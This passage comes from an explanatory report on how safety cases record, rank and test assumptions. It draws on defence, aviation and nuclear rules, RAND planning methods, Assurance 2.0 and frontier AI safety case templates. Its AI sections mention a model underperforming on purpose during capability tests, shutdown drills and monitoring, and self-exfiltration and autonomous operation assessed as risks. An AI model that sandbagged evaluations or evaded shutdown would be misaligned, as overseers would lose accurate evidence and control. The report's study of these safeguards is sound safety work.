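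Assumptions can also be lost when equipment passes to a new contractor, because the original contractor may not have to deliver the full safety case and information set. The Ministry of Defence notes that if it wants to pass support to a third party, the contract must explicitly provide for delivery of the safety case. Otherwise, the new contractor may get the summaries, with their assumptions about safe use, but not the assumptions behind the original failure calculations.

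### One owner for a military aircraft

The rules for military aircraft set strict requirements for who owns a safety case but are vague about assumptions. Regulatory Article 1205, the Military Aviation Authority's *Air System Safety Cases*, uses "shall" for regulations and "should" for acceptable ways of meeting them, followed by separate guidance. "Should" is firmer here than in ordinary English, because an organisation needs agreement to meet a regulation in another way.

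Each aircraft safety case must have a single owner at a time. For a new aircraft, the first owner is the official accountable for the procurement programme. Before service flying puts anyone at risk, ownership passes to the operating duty holder, who is responsible for managing the risk to life, or to an equivalent manager at a civilian company. That person must formally declare that all risks to life from the aircraft are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable.

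Assumptions come up only in the guidance on this declaration, where the authority describes the declaration as resting on an "auditable record of key Air Safety related assumptions, decisions and arguments". No "shall" or "should" in the article requires the owner to compile this record, and the guidance does not explain which assumptions are key. A duty holder who signs a personal declaration has a good reason to want the record, but its quality probably depends on the duty holder.

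The review rules would catch some failed assumptions without any register. The owner should review the safety case at least once every 12 months and whenever a new duty holder takes over. The owner should also review it after an accident, a design change or a change in how or where the aircraft operates, and when anyone proposes changing its retirement date. Organisations that supply parts of the safety case should tell the owner about deficiencies that might affect it. These triggers work better for assumptions that fail through a visible event, such as a decision to keep an aircraft flying for another ten years, than for those that fail gradually. If mechanics slowly fall behind on a task that the engineers assumed they would do on time, there may be no single event to report.

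The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, which gives guidance on meeting the article, includes a worked example in which one claim is that flying orders comply with the regulations and mitigate the hazards. The authority points out that this claim assumes somebody has identified all credible hazards. It labels this Assumption 11 and says it would need justification elsewhere in the safety case, most likely through the operator's safety management system.

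Given that caveat, the example lists three kinds of evidence for the claim: formal endorsement of the orders, an effective process for reviewing them, and checks that the orders comply with the regulations and deal clearly with the identified hazards. None of these would reveal a hazard that nobody had thought of. Assumption 11 has a number and a rough indication of where its justification belongs, but no owner or date.

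The authority is more thorough about evidence than about assumptions. It wants individuals to know which evidence they own, so that they can report weaknesses as part of their normal work. If a squadron relies on logbooks to show that its crews fly often enough, it also needs evidence that supervisors check the logbooks every month. Nothing comparable applies to Assumption 11, even though a missing hazard could damage the argument more than an out-of-date logbook.

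The authority's advice on outside training schools is a better model for handling assumptions, although the authority does not present it as one. A squadron may be unable to justify every qualification that a separate school awards, so it has to take the school's standards partly on trust. The authority suggests that the safety case set out the agreed course content and the standard that students must reach. It also calls for a robust plan for the school to report any shortfall in training, so that the owner of the safety case can assess the effect. The squadron can test new arrivals itself as well. The safety case still depends on the school, but these reports and tests can reveal when training falls short.

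A register kept apart from the argument may not show what depends on each assumption. The authority makes a similar criticism of spreadsheets full of links, and quotes complaints about "impenetrable paper" from the review of the 2006 Nimrod crash. It accepts that such a spreadsheet may be a sensible way to reach scattered evidence, but without a structured argument it regards the spreadsheet as an unexplained and potentially irrelevant collection. Likewise, an entry reading "5,000 kilometres a year" in an assumptions list does not show that the brake calculation depends on it, and SMP12 does not call for that link. A GSN diagram would show the link, so a project has good reason to keep both and use the same identifier for the assumption in each.

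### Nuclear operating rules

Licence Condition 23, a standard condition of British nuclear site licences, gives some assumptions legal force. It requires the licensee to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. The safety case must identify the conditions and limits necessary in the interests of safety. These become operating rules, and the licensee must keep its operations within them at all times.

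Suppose the analysis of a reactor assumes that at least two cooling pumps are available whenever the reactor runs. If this assumption is made an operating rule, rather than left in an appendix for reviewers to find, staff know what they must check and when they must act, even if they have not read the analysis. The rule works much like a defence caveat, except that the limit need not be temporary and the duty to obey it comes from the licence.

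Turning an assumption into an operating rule works well when staff can measure or count what it concerns, such as a temperature, the number of working pumps or the time since the last inspection. It works much less well for assumptions about the analysis itself. For example, "all credible hazards have been identified" would not be a useful operating rule, because no control room instrument would show that staff had broken it.

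## Ranking assumptions by how much the conclusion depends on them

An engineer who maintains a register of several hundred assumptions cannot investigate them all, and most are not worth investigating. Supporters of ranking therefore argue that a register helps only if it separates the few assumptions that determine the outcome from the rest. Military planning and nuclear risk analysis each have a well-developed method for doing this. Planners at RAND, an American research institute, look for assumptions whose failure would force a change of plan. Nuclear analysts replace an assumption with a reasonable alternative and recalculate the risk.

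### Finding the assumptions in a plan

James Dewar and three colleagues described Assumption-Based Planning in a 1993 RAND report for the US Army, which had previously planned mainly by extrapolating trends. The method starts from an existing plan and defines an assumption as any assertion about the future that the plan depends on, however certain it seems. The RAND team would treat even a factual-sounding statement such as "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" as an assumption, because somebody inferred the number from indirect measurements.

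To find implicit assumptions, analysts go through the organisation's stated plans and ask what would have to be true for each decision to be right. Statements that reflect a real choice are the most useful. For example, an army that decides to stress attack over defence is probably counting on some feature of future wars. Analysts learn little from a promise to train the best possible soldiers, because no army would plan to do the opposite.

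The team applied this to a draft army doctrine and concluded that it depended on American long-range weapons being effective, which the drafters had not stated. To support this conclusion, the team had to show where the doctrine relied on the weapons, how their absence would weaken it, and that the drafters had not discussed what to do in that case. After interviewing the drafters, the team agreed with them on a list of 23 assumptions, eight of them implicit.

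Asked about the insulin pump's safety case, the same questions would bring out its reliance on a complete hazard log.

Dewar's 2002 handbook for RAND also suggests an easy technique: circulate the list with the caveat "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of". A newcomer may then add an assumption that had seemed too obvious to write down. Dewar reports that some of the most critical implicit assumptions are found this way.

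### Load-bearing and vulnerable

In 1993, Dewar and his colleagues called an assumption "important" if its negation would lead to significant changes in the plan. The word was awkward, because an assumption can concern something the organisation cares deeply about and still fail this test. The Army had spent heavily on preparing to fight alongside allies, but its doctrine would stay the same if it fought a war alone. By contrast, the doctrine would need significant changes if the Army's long-range weapons stopped working. By 2002 Dewar had replaced "important" with "load-bearing".

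An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event, even an unlikely one, could make it fail within the period the plan covers. To collect such events, the RAND team asked 16 experts to imagine waking after 30 years' sleep and having to guess the Army's new missions. Each could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world. The questions showed which changes the experts thought could matter, and the team compared those changes with the 23 assumptions. Four assumptions were selected for detailed study.

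A safety case needs both the negation test and the vulnerability test. The negation test alone would retain most of the premises in a tightly built argument. The pump, for example, is not adequately safe if any one of its three hazard claims is false. The vulnerability test then identifies the premises that could plausibly fail.

The Army exercise also supports the worry that important assumptions go unstated. The team printed nine sample assumptions from its list and judged in retrospect that only the implicit ones were arguably important. If that pattern is common, an engineer who compiles a register by copying the stated assumptions will get a long list that omits the critical ones. But this is a single case, and the team that judged the implicit assumptions important had also found them.

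Evidence that the method prevents surprises is also thin. Dewar concedes that prevented surprises are hard to count, and relies on anecdotes from his own work. In late 2000, for example, he pointed out to a manufacturer that its plans seemed to assume continued economic growth. The head of planning was surprised, then agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished.

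### Signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions

For each assumption on the short list, planners look for signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions. A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly indicates a change in the assumption's vulnerability. A shaping action is a step to control whether the assumption fails, and a hedging action prepares the organisation in case it does.

The armoured vehicle's brake calculation assumes that it travels no more than 5,000 kilometres a year. A reading of 4,000 kilometres by June would be a signpost. Capping the distance driven in training would be a shaping action, and arranging extra brake inspections in advance would be a hedging action. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson later adapted these ideas to the monitoring of systems in service.

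Good signposts can be hard to find. The RAND team considered one future in which the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's peacekeeper. A single UN intervention would not show that this had happened, and neither would interventions in three of the next four conflicts. Planners have to judge what combination of events would be enough.

They must also decide which actions cannot wait. The team's rule is to wait if a signpost will give enough warning, or if the action is quick enough to take after the assumption has failed. Otherwise, the organisation should consider acting now. Two equally load-bearing assumptions may therefore need different treatment. For example, annual mileage rises gradually over months, while a faulty batch of brake pads might give no warning.

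### Key assumptions in nuclear risk analysis

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets reactor operators support some requests with a probabilistic risk assessment. This model combines the chances of equipment failures and human errors to estimate, among other things, how often the reactor core would be damaged. The operator compares the estimate with a limit.

Such models contain many assumptions, and the NRC wants to know which are "key". An older NRC definition reserves the term mainly for assumptions on issues with no agreed approach, made "in the knowledge that a different reasonable alternative assumption would produce different results". In the NRC report *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NUREG-1855), Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) tie the term more closely to the decision, calling an assumption key if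 it could cause the calculated risk to challenge or exceed the limit. This is very close to Dewar's "load-bearing", though Dewar considers the effect on a plan rather than on a calculated risk.

Their procedure is roughly as follows. The analyst

1. lists the points where the model depends on a choice between credible approaches;
2. removes those that do not affect the decision at hand;
3. removes those settled by a "consensus model", meaning one that experts have published, reviewed and widely adopted;
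4. makes a deliberately pessimistic substitution for each that remains, and recalculates;
5. tries realistic alternatives wherever the pessimistic result breaches the limit.

Drouin and colleagues illustrate step 4 with a plant whose estimated core damage frequency is 3 in 100,000 per year, against a limit of 5 in 100,000, about 1.7 times the estimate. Suppose an assumption affects only the chance that a particular pump fails. The analyst sets that chance to 100% and recalculates. If the core damage frequency rises by a factor of less than 1.7, no assumption about the pump's reliability can push the frequency over the limit by itself, and the analyst can stop. If it rises by more, the assumption is potentially key.

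The analyst next finds the break-even point. In the same illustration, suppose that the model gives the pump a 1% chance of failure, and that the core damage frequency would be 11 times as high if the pump were certain to fail. The frequency rises linearly with the pump's chance of failure, so it reaches the limit when that chance is about 7.6%. The analyst then asks whether any credible evidence supports a figure that high.

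Recalculating a result can reveal an effect that few reviewers would predict from reading the assumption in a list. Drouin and colleagues take published failure data for two valves in a system that fails only if neither valve opens. Each valve has an average failure probability of 1.5 in 1,000. If analysts treat their uncertainty about the two valves as independent, they multiply the averages and get 2.3 in a million. But both estimates come from the same data, so if one is too low, the other is too. Allowing for this raises the answer to 6.0 in a million, which is 2.7 times higher. Whether this makes independence a key assumption depends on how much the valves contribute to the risk of core damage and how close the plant is to its limit.

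The ranking also affects what the regulator examines. The commission's Regulatory Guide 1.200 describes how an operator can show that its risk model is good enough to support a decision. According to the notice issuing the guide's third revision (NRC, 2020), following the guide removes the need for an in-depth review of the underlying model, so reviewers can focus on key assumptions and areas identified by peer reviewers. NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1395* (2022), a marked-up text for a possible fourth revision, records that the third also expanded the guidance on key assumptions. Focusing on these assumptions uses reviewers' time efficiently if the ranking is right. But if an analyst wrongly leaves an assumption off the list, reviewers have less reason to look at it than if there had been no list.

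Step 3 carries the most obvious risk of this kind. It exempts an assumption from testing because experts agree on it, whereas Dewar and his colleagues thought that judgements an organisation had come to treat as facts were most likely to cause serious disruption. Drouin and colleagues limit the exemption by requiring the consensus to cover the specific use, and analysts must still account for uncertainty in the model's numerical inputs. Step 3 would still exempt an assumption that the whole profession gets wrong.

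### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a company argues that an AI model is safe to release because it cannot reliably carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. This is an inability argument, a common type of AI safety argument. The company decides that the model's success rate on such attacks must be below 10%. It sets 60 independent test tasks, and the model fails all of them.

Zero successes do not prove a success rate of zero. The 95% upper bound is the rate p at which 60 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

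(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 4.9%

That is comfortably below the limit. But the calculation assumes that the tests draw out everything the model can do, and that the graders recognise every success. If e is the fraction of true successes that testing draws out, and g is the fraction of those that graders recognise, the bound becomes

4.87% ÷ (e × g)

Suppose testing draws out only a third of true successes, perhaps because the testers used poor instructions or gave the model too little time. The bound rises to 14.6%, and the company can no longer claim to be below the limit. If testing instead draws out every success but graders miss 2% of them, the bound becomes 5.0% and the claim still holds. Under these alternatives, only the testing assumption is load-bearing, so the company should give it an owner and spend money on checking it. The grading assumption can remain an ordinary entry.

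The calculation also assumes that the 60 results are independent. If the tasks are 20 sets of three near-copies, and the model always passes or fails a whole set together, the company has only 20 independent results. The bound is then 13.9%, and the conclusion fails again. An analyst who varied only e and g would miss this, because the assumption lies in the choice of formula. Drouin and colleagues similarly distinguish assumptions that change a number in a risk model from those that change its structure. Testing the structural ones usually means rebuilding part of the model.

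### Assumptions that fail together

Changing one assumption at a time can make a weak argument look sound. In the AI example, if testing draws out 60% of true successes, the bound is 8.1%. If instead graders miss a quarter of successes, it is 6.5%. Both bounds are acceptable. But if both problems occur, the bound is 10.8%, which reverses the conclusion even though neither assumption is load-bearing alone. The two failures may also share a cause, since a team in a hurry might easily both test and grade badly.

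Testing every combination of failed assumptions soon becomes impractical. M assumptions that could each fail in one way have 2ᴹ − 1 combinations of failures, so ten assumptions have 1,023. Dewar and his colleagues at RAND advise planners to consider assumptions one at a time and study a combination only if it clearly has special effects. That may be reasonable for planners who have to imagine a whole future world for each failure, but it is too lenient for a safety case in which a computer can recalculate the result.

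A better approach, proposed by Drouin and colleagues, is to group assumptions that affect the same function and test each group together. When a nuclear plant loses outside power, for example, its batteries last longer if operators switch off equipment they do not need. Many diesel generators need battery power to start, so if operators are slow to restart a failed generator, the batteries may be too flat to start it. Smoke or heat could both hinder the operators and damage the equipment. An analyst who tested the assumptions about batteries, operators and generators separately would understate the danger. Grouping keeps the number of tests manageable, but it works only if the analyst notices that the assumptions are connected.

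### Choosing a reasonable alternative

In the formula, e and g have the same effect, so the conclusion would fail if graders missed more than about half of all successes, just as it does when testing draws out less than half. The grading assumption looked harmless only because the example supposed that graders miss 2% of successes. The difference in rank comes entirely from a judgement about how bad grading and testing could plausibly be, and a company that wants to release its model has an incentive to make that judgement generously.

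Drouin and colleagues try to constrain the choice by requiring a sound technical basis for each alternative. Analysts often multiply or divide a number by 2, 5 or 10 to see how the result changes, and under the guidance they should justify the factor from an understanding of the particular issue. The guidance also refers them to the industry's Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) for advice on choosing a range. Much still depends on judgement. Participants in a workshop documented by the NRC raised 133 sources of uncertainty in nuclear risk models and ranked each topic high, medium or low, and the workshop record describes these rankings as subjective.

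Publishing the break-even point is a stronger safeguard than any rule about reasonableness. The company could state that its conclusion holds only if testing draws out at least 49% of true successes, assuming perfect grading. A critic who believes the real figure is 40% can then reject the conclusion without redoing the analysis. This also gives the company less control over the ranking, because readers can judge for themselves what is plausible.

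Dewar and his colleagues admit that there is no absolute measure of importance, and that office politics may influence which assumptions people call important. They want planners to err on the side of inclusion and to cut assumptions from the list only with the agreement or explicit authority of the organisation's leaders. They give the example of the military threat in Europe disappearing, which planners might have cut as too unlikely but which then happened.

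### Arguments without a number

Many safety arguments contain nothing to recalculate. No formula connects the pump's safety to the completeness of its hazard log, for example.

Dewar's version of the test still works here, because it depends only on whether the decision would change. The pump would not count as adequately safe if the log omitted a serious hazard, so the assumption that the log is complete is load-bearing. Reports of allergic reactions to earlier pumps suggest that it is also vulnerable. This ranking is rough, and two competent reviewers may disagree about it with no calculation to show who is right. But even a rough ranking would place the hazard log above the doubt about the word processor, which is most of what a busy reviewer needs.

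Drouin and colleagues acknowledge that no risk analysis, even a quantitative one, can address failure mechanisms nobody knows about, because there is nothing to put into the model. The commission relies on several layers of protection, generous safety margins and monitoring of the plant in operation to guard against these mechanisms.

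## Replacing assumptions with claims, objections and monitoring

Ranking identifies the assumptions that matter most, but leaves them as assumptions. Supporters of a stricter approach think engineers should turn an important assumption into a claim and support it with evidence, invite people to attack it, or check whether it stays true once the system is in use. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) set out a demanding version of this view in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*. Assurance 2.0 is their method for building and judging safety arguments.

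### Side-claims

Each step in an Assurance 2.0 argument has a parent claim and one or more subclaims that support it. It often also has a side-claim, which states why the subclaims are enough. In the insulin pump argument, the subclaims cover the three known hazards, and the side-claim is that there are no other credible ones. The logical form is

side-claim ∧ subclaims ⇒ parent claim

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) concede that a side-claim could just as well be another subclaim. They keep it separate because the conditions on a piece of reasoning are often the main source of remaining doubt, and reviewers examine those conditions better when they are visible.

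Most safety arguments are inductive, but Bloomfield and Rushby want every reasoning step to be deductive, so that if the subclaims and side-claim are true, the parent claim must be true. This standard helps reveal hidden assumptions, because an author who finds a gap has to fill it, usually by writing down a premise that was implicit, or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

Bloomfield and Rushby require the argument as a whole to be indefeasible, meaning that its authors have considered and answered objections so thoroughly that no remaining credible doubt could change the decision. This is a higher standard than having a true conclusion, which a weak argument can reach by luck.

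### From assumption to objection

Suppose the pump's engineers first wrote "the hazard log contains all credible hazards" as an assumption. Under Assurance 2.0 they would make it a side-claim and need evidence for it. They might cite the experience of the people who compiled the log, their method and a search of accident reports for similar pumps.

A reviewer who is still uneasy can attach a defeater, a stated reason why some part of the argument might be wrong. At first this may be as vague as "I think something is missing". Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, treat even this as enough to keep the case open. Their software marks the side-claim as unsupported, along with every claim above it, including the main claim that the pump is safe. It does not mark the main claim as false, because a pump can be safe even if the argument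 for its safety is incomplete.

Suppose the reviewer then finds the reports of allergic reactions to earlier pumps. The vague doubt is now a specific objection supported by evidence. If the new pump contains none of the materials that caused the reactions, the engineers can refute the objection and leave their argument unchanged. Otherwise they must change the pump or the argument, perhaps by adding a fourth subclaim about allergic reactions and supporting it with tests of the materials. They then mark the defeater as addressed and keep it, with a note of what they changed, so that the next reviewer with the same worry can find the answer.

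Objections can also show that the main claim is unclear. In an example from Bloomfield and colleagues, an electrician has installed a light and argues that it is OK because the bulb, switch and wiring are OK. An objector points out that any of the three might soon fail. Fitting a long-life bulb answers only part of the objection. The better response is to rewrite the main claim so that "OK" covers a stated period as well as today.

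Some doubts will remain. For instance, a system may tolerate two faults, and its engineers may have good evidence that no mission will produce more, but a third fault is still possible. Bloomfield and Rushby would have the engineers estimate the likelihood and consequences of a third fault, decide whether to accept the risk, and record the decision in the case as a residual doubt. Small doubts can also add up. When a program that checks software leaves warnings it cannot resolve, people have to review them by hand and may make mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that ten such warnings might be acceptable but a hundred would not. Similarly, a hundred accepted assumptions in a register could together pose an unacceptable risk, even if the risk from each is small.

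### Objections in GSN

Version 3 of the GSN standard, from the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, adds a dialectic extension for the same purpose. A critic draws a special arrow from a counter-argument to the disputed part of the diagram. The arrow can point to an element or to a link between two elements, so the critic can accept the evidence but dispute the inference from it. In Assurance 2.0, each reasoning step has its own box, so the critic points to the box. The two notations can therefore express much the same objections.

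GSN and Assurance 2.0 differ mainly in how they treat an unanswered objection. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, GSN has no "unsupported" status. It leaves experts to judge how much of the case an objection undermines, and authors to choose whether objections appear in the finished diagram. A GSN author could therefore publish an argument without the objections that shaped it. The Assurance 2.0 software makes an open objection harder to ignore, since the whole case stays open until somebody deals with it. This also lets any reviewer hold up a case with a vague doubt, so somebody needs the authority to dismiss objections and should have to give a reason.

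### An argument about AI and cyberattacks

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to a published template for an inability argument about cyberattacks, and expands part of the template with invented details. Nobody can test a model for unforeseen kinds of attack, so this part of the argument relies on a fast response. In the example, the company claims that it can detect a novel AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days, allowing one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down.

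The side-claim is that the company carries out these steps one after another without delay. The three allowances already add up to seven days, so if an attack were discovered on a Friday evening and nobody started revising the safety case until Monday, the company could miss its limit. Without the side-claim, a reader could easily overlook this risk.

The company cites a successful test of its emergency procedure as evidence that it can shut the model down within a day. Another side-claim is that this test was representative of real conditions. Barrett and colleagues attach a defeater citing evidence that decision-makers under pressure to keep the system online did not follow the procedure. The test may show that staff know how to switch the model off, but not that executives will let them when the company would lose a great deal of money.

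### Putting numbers on confidence

Barrett and colleagues then estimated how confident a reader should be in the seven-day claim. They assigned illustrative probabilities of 60% to 90% to three judgements about evidence and four side-claims. Multiplying these seven probabilities gives about 17%. Adding up the doubts, a more cautious method, gives zero confidence. For 95% confidence in this part of the argument, each element would need about 99.3%, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. The full safety case would have many more elements. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can justify such high figures, and agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that the numbers are most useful for comparing versions of an argument.

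Multiplying probabilities also gives authors an incentive to leave out claims. A developer could raise the reported confidence from 17% to 22% by deleting the side-claim about delays, which has a probability of 80%, even though the company would respond no faster. Bloomfield and Rushby would allow assessors to raise the figure for a more thorough argument, but Barrett and colleagues point out that such adjustments are subjective.

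Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either calculation for general use, and instead choose a formula according to how the subclaims are related. For steps that depend on one another, like detection, revision and shutdown, they still multiply the confidences. For independent kinds of evidence about the same claim, they multiply the doubts. If testing leaves a 5% doubt and an automated analysis of the code leaves 10%, the two together leave 0.5%. But if assessors are only 90% confident in the side-claim that the two methods are independent and different enough, overall confidence falls to 89.5%. This shows how much can depend on one side-claim, though it is odd that the result is lower than the 95% from testing alone, because adding a second method should not make the testing less convincing.

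In another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, a company argues that its software is correct because it passed its tests. The argument depends on the test oracle, the procedure that decides whether each output is right. At first the company assumes, with 92% confidence, that the oracle is correct. It then replaces this assumption with a claim, supported by reviews of the oracle and evidence that the specification is testable, and confidence in the oracle rises to 98%. In a more detailed model of the same example, requiring a testable specification lowers the chance that faulty software passes the tests, from 33% to 13%. Bloomfield and Rushby made up the inputs, so these figures illustrate the reasoning and are not measurements.

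Averages can make an important assumption look unimportant. In the simpler version of the oracle example, Bloomfield and Rushby average the confidence in the tests (97%), the specification (99%) and the oracle (92%) to get 96% for the software. If confidence in the oracle were only 50%, the average would still be 82%, although the test results would mean very little. Bloomfield and Rushby apply numbers only to arguments they have already judged sound, and that earlier judgement would presumably rule this argument out.

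Other methods have the same weakness. Graydon and Holloway examined one in a study for NASA, which Bloomfield and Rushby discuss. With that method, confidence that the hazard list was complete could fall from 99.9% to 0.01% while confidence in safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Bloomfield and Rushby avoid this particular result by multiplying by the confidence in the side-claim.

Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, propose keeping the assumption inside the claim. "The pump is safe" becomes "the pump is safe, given yearly servicing", and each claim higher up inherits the condition, so a reader of the main claim can see what it depends on. An analyst who needs a single figure can combine the two cases. They use a form of logic that tracks uncertainty separately, but ordinary probabilities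 show the idea. Suppose confidence in the pump is 95% with yearly servicing and 40% without it, and servicing is 80% likely. Overall confidence is then

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 40% = 84%

The gap between 95% and 40% roughly measures how load-bearing the assumption is. An analyst has to estimate both figures to do the calculation, and so has to at least consider what happens if the assumption fails.

All these methods need probability estimates. Barrett and colleagues had 50 instances of the language model GPT-4o-mini, each in the role of a different expert, estimate the chance that each of the template's eight defeaters would prove correct. The procedure had done well on 100 general forecasting questions, but for seven of the eight defeaters its estimates all fell between 62% and 73%. Repeated runs gave similar answers, which is evidence of consistency but little evidence of accuracy. Such a narrow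 range is also little help in deciding which defeater to investigate first.

Barrett and colleagues also suggest ranking doubts by a score, which adds a doubt's probability to its impact on the main claim and divides the sum by the effort needed to resolve it. In their example, a doubt about detecting attacks scores 1.38, and the doubt about executives refusing to shut the model down scores 0.85. The probabilities are 0.75 and 0.65, but the impacts are only 0.08 and 0.03, so how much the conclusion depends on each doubt has little effect on its score. They recommend testing different weights. A team that wanted to deal with load-bearing assumptions first would have to give impact far more weight.

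### Watching an assumption in service

Evidence gathered before release cannot show what people will do afterwards. Leveson (2015), in *A systems approach to risk management through leading safety indicators*, proposes looking for warning signs that an assumption behind a system's design or operation has failed or is weakening. These assumption-based leading indicators build on Dewar's signposts. Leveson wants organisations to record how they will check each indicator and what they will do if it reveals a problem.

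UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products, connects such measurements to the safety case through safety performance indicators. Each indicator compares a measurement with a threshold and relates to a particular claim. Suppose a developer claims that its cars almost never pass within a metre of a pedestrian at speed. If road data show too many close passes, the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt and the crash rate still looks good.

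In a dynamic safety case, developers keep updating the argument as new data arrive. In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, Cârlan and colleagues (2024) propose a system for doing this with AI models. It would combine safety performance indicators with arguments that software can partly check, and they demonstrate it on a cyber safety case template. The system would only partly automate revisions, and they stress that the original argument still has to be correct.

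A company could monitor the shutdown assumption in a similar way. The assumption is that the company will take the model offline within 24 hours of learning that its safety claim is false, even at great cost. The details here are illustrative, apart from the 24-hour limit.

- **Measurement:** every three months, a person outside the product team orders an unannounced shutdown for a small share of real customers. That person records the time from the order to the last response those customers receive.
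- **Warning threshold:** 18 hours. The owner of the assumption must find the cause of the delay and repeat the drill within a month.
- **Failure threshold:** 24 hours, or any refusal by an executive to proceed. The company marks the claim as unsupported and withdraws the model from every use that depends on it. Before restoring access, it gives an independent body the power to order a shutdown and passes another drill.

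Barrett and colleagues suggest independent oversight of shutdown decisions as one response if their defeater proves correct. The warning threshold gives the company time to act before the claim fails. Drills that briefly cut off service to a few customers would be better evidence than a planned rehearsal, but executives might accept an outage like that and still resist one that could last for months.

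### Assumptions that remain

The assumption that the company will detect every novel attack within a day is much harder to monitor. The company can measure how quickly it noticed the attacks it found, but attacks it never noticed do not appear in the data, so its record could look perfect even if the assumption were false. Barrett and colleagues note that attackers work to avoid detection and have sometimes exploited weaknesses for long periods without anyone noticing. The company monitors because it cannot foresee novel attacks, which also makes it hard to estimate the risk that its monitoring will miss one. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, which could mean limiting the damage an unforeseen attack can do.

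Arguing for an assumption also produces new ones, and even in Assurance 2.0 support must stop somewhere. Bloomfield and colleagues let authors designate an unsupported claim as an assumption, or an unanswered objection as a residual risk. The software then treats the claim as true and the objection as false. Authors must justify both designations, but the software cannot distinguish a good justification from a poor one. Bloomfield and colleagues also acknowledge that a judgement of indefeasibility may rest on a hazard analysis, which nobody can declare perfect.

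Some premises may end up outside the argument. To keep arguments short, Bloomfield and Rushby put technical theories and the details of hazard analysis in separate documents, which specialists write and review. The author must still argue that each document is credible and suits the system. This division of labour is sensible, but a reviewer who wants to check a premise in one of these documents must again leave the argument to find it.

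The value of objections depends on who raises them. Barrett and colleagues worry that developers who want to release a model will look for reasons to call it safe. They recommend challenges from within the team, then from colleagues who did not work on the case, and finally from outsiders, citing an outside review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of accidental launch. They expect the biases of developers and critics to largely cancel out, as with opposing lawyers in court. That seems optimistic when the developer controls what outsiders can see and for how long.

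A lack of objections is also hard to interpret. The Assurance 2.0 software treats every reasoning step as sound unless somebody attaches a defeater. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer this to a tick-box because a defeater records why a step is unsound. But a step that several experts have examined and approved can look the same as one that nobody has read. A register that recorded the last reviewer and the review date would show the difference.

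## Assumption lists in frontier AI safety case sketches

Safety case sketches for frontier AI are usually about a hypothetical model, which cannot be tested. They list assumptions partly to show researchers and critics what nobody has yet demonstrated.

In *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, AISI points out that anyone who cites capability tests to show that a model is safe is already making an inability argument, usually without writing it down. AISI thinks that writing the argument down makes specific disagreements easier to find and shows how the argument might fail for later models. The published sketches vary widely in what assumptions they list, which affects how well they do this.

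### The cyber inability template

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out an argument that a model cannot help attackers enough to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. This is the template that Barrett and colleagues later examined with Assurance 2.0. The developer

1. divides cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use known techniques, and novel ones;
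2. describes risk models for the conventional attacks, each with an attacker, a method and a target;
3. chooses proxy tasks, which are exercises that stand in for the real attack;
4. sets a threshold score for each task;
5. decides how to run the tests, for example with the model working alone or with a person using it;
6. shows that the scores stayed below the thresholds and that the testing drew out the model's full ability.

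In the worked example, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with $1,000 and a few weeks. The risk is that the model helps this person find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver retrieves a hidden string from a target system. The model passes the safety test if it does not raise the analyst to the next tier, an "apprentice" with one to three years of professional experience. For novel attacks, the developer relies on monitoring and a fast response.

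Each step of the breakdown has a side-claim saying why it is adequate, eight in all. Goemans and colleagues offer evidence or further argument for five of them. They leave the other three as assumptions:

- conventional and novel attacks together cover every cyberattack that matters;
- the proxy tasks are adequate if the choice of tasks and the thresholds are;
- testing misses a capability only if the testers do too little or the model underperforms on purpose.

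Each of the three assumptions is that a list is complete. The definitions that Goemans and colleagues give do not quite make conventional and novel attacks opposites, although they regard the first assumption as logically true on that basis. They define a conventional attack as one that uses techniques that are well understood and currently observed, and a novel attack as one that uses methods that are currently unknown. A technique that researchers have published but no attacker has tried fits neither definition. The last assumption has a similar gap. By definition, testers do too little if they fall short of what an attacker could foreseeably achieve. If attackers later invent a method that nobody could have foreseen, the tests will have missed a capability for a reason on neither list. These gaps are easy to find because the assumptions are labelled, which supports the case for labelling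 them.

Several other premises have no label. One is that a model that cannot support the simplest attacks is unlikely to support harder ones, which the text gives as the reason developers need to evaluate at least the "easiest" risk models. A company could rely on this premise to stop after a few tests. The premise would be wrong if a model were useless to a beginner, who needs help at every stage, but saved an expert weeks of work on one difficult stage.

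A second unlabelled premise is in a definition. "Uplift" means raising an attacker to the level of a higher tier, so a model that let each data analyst launch fifty times as many crude attacks would provide no uplift. Goemans and colleagues say in their conclusion that later work should cover the number of attacks as well as their sophistication. But anyone who reads the table of definitions only for vocabulary will miss the premise, much as a reviewer can miss a factual claim in a GSN context box, although the notation they use, Claims Arguments Evidence, has no such box. They mark only some upper claims as out of scope, including the claim that individually acceptable risks are acceptable together.

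The template also covers only attacks by people using a model as a tool. Goemans and colleagues (2024) described autonomous attacks by models as speculative and left them to later research. By February 2026, Anthropic was assessing "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation" as a risk from its model Claude Opus 4.6, according to a review by the AI evaluator METR (2026).

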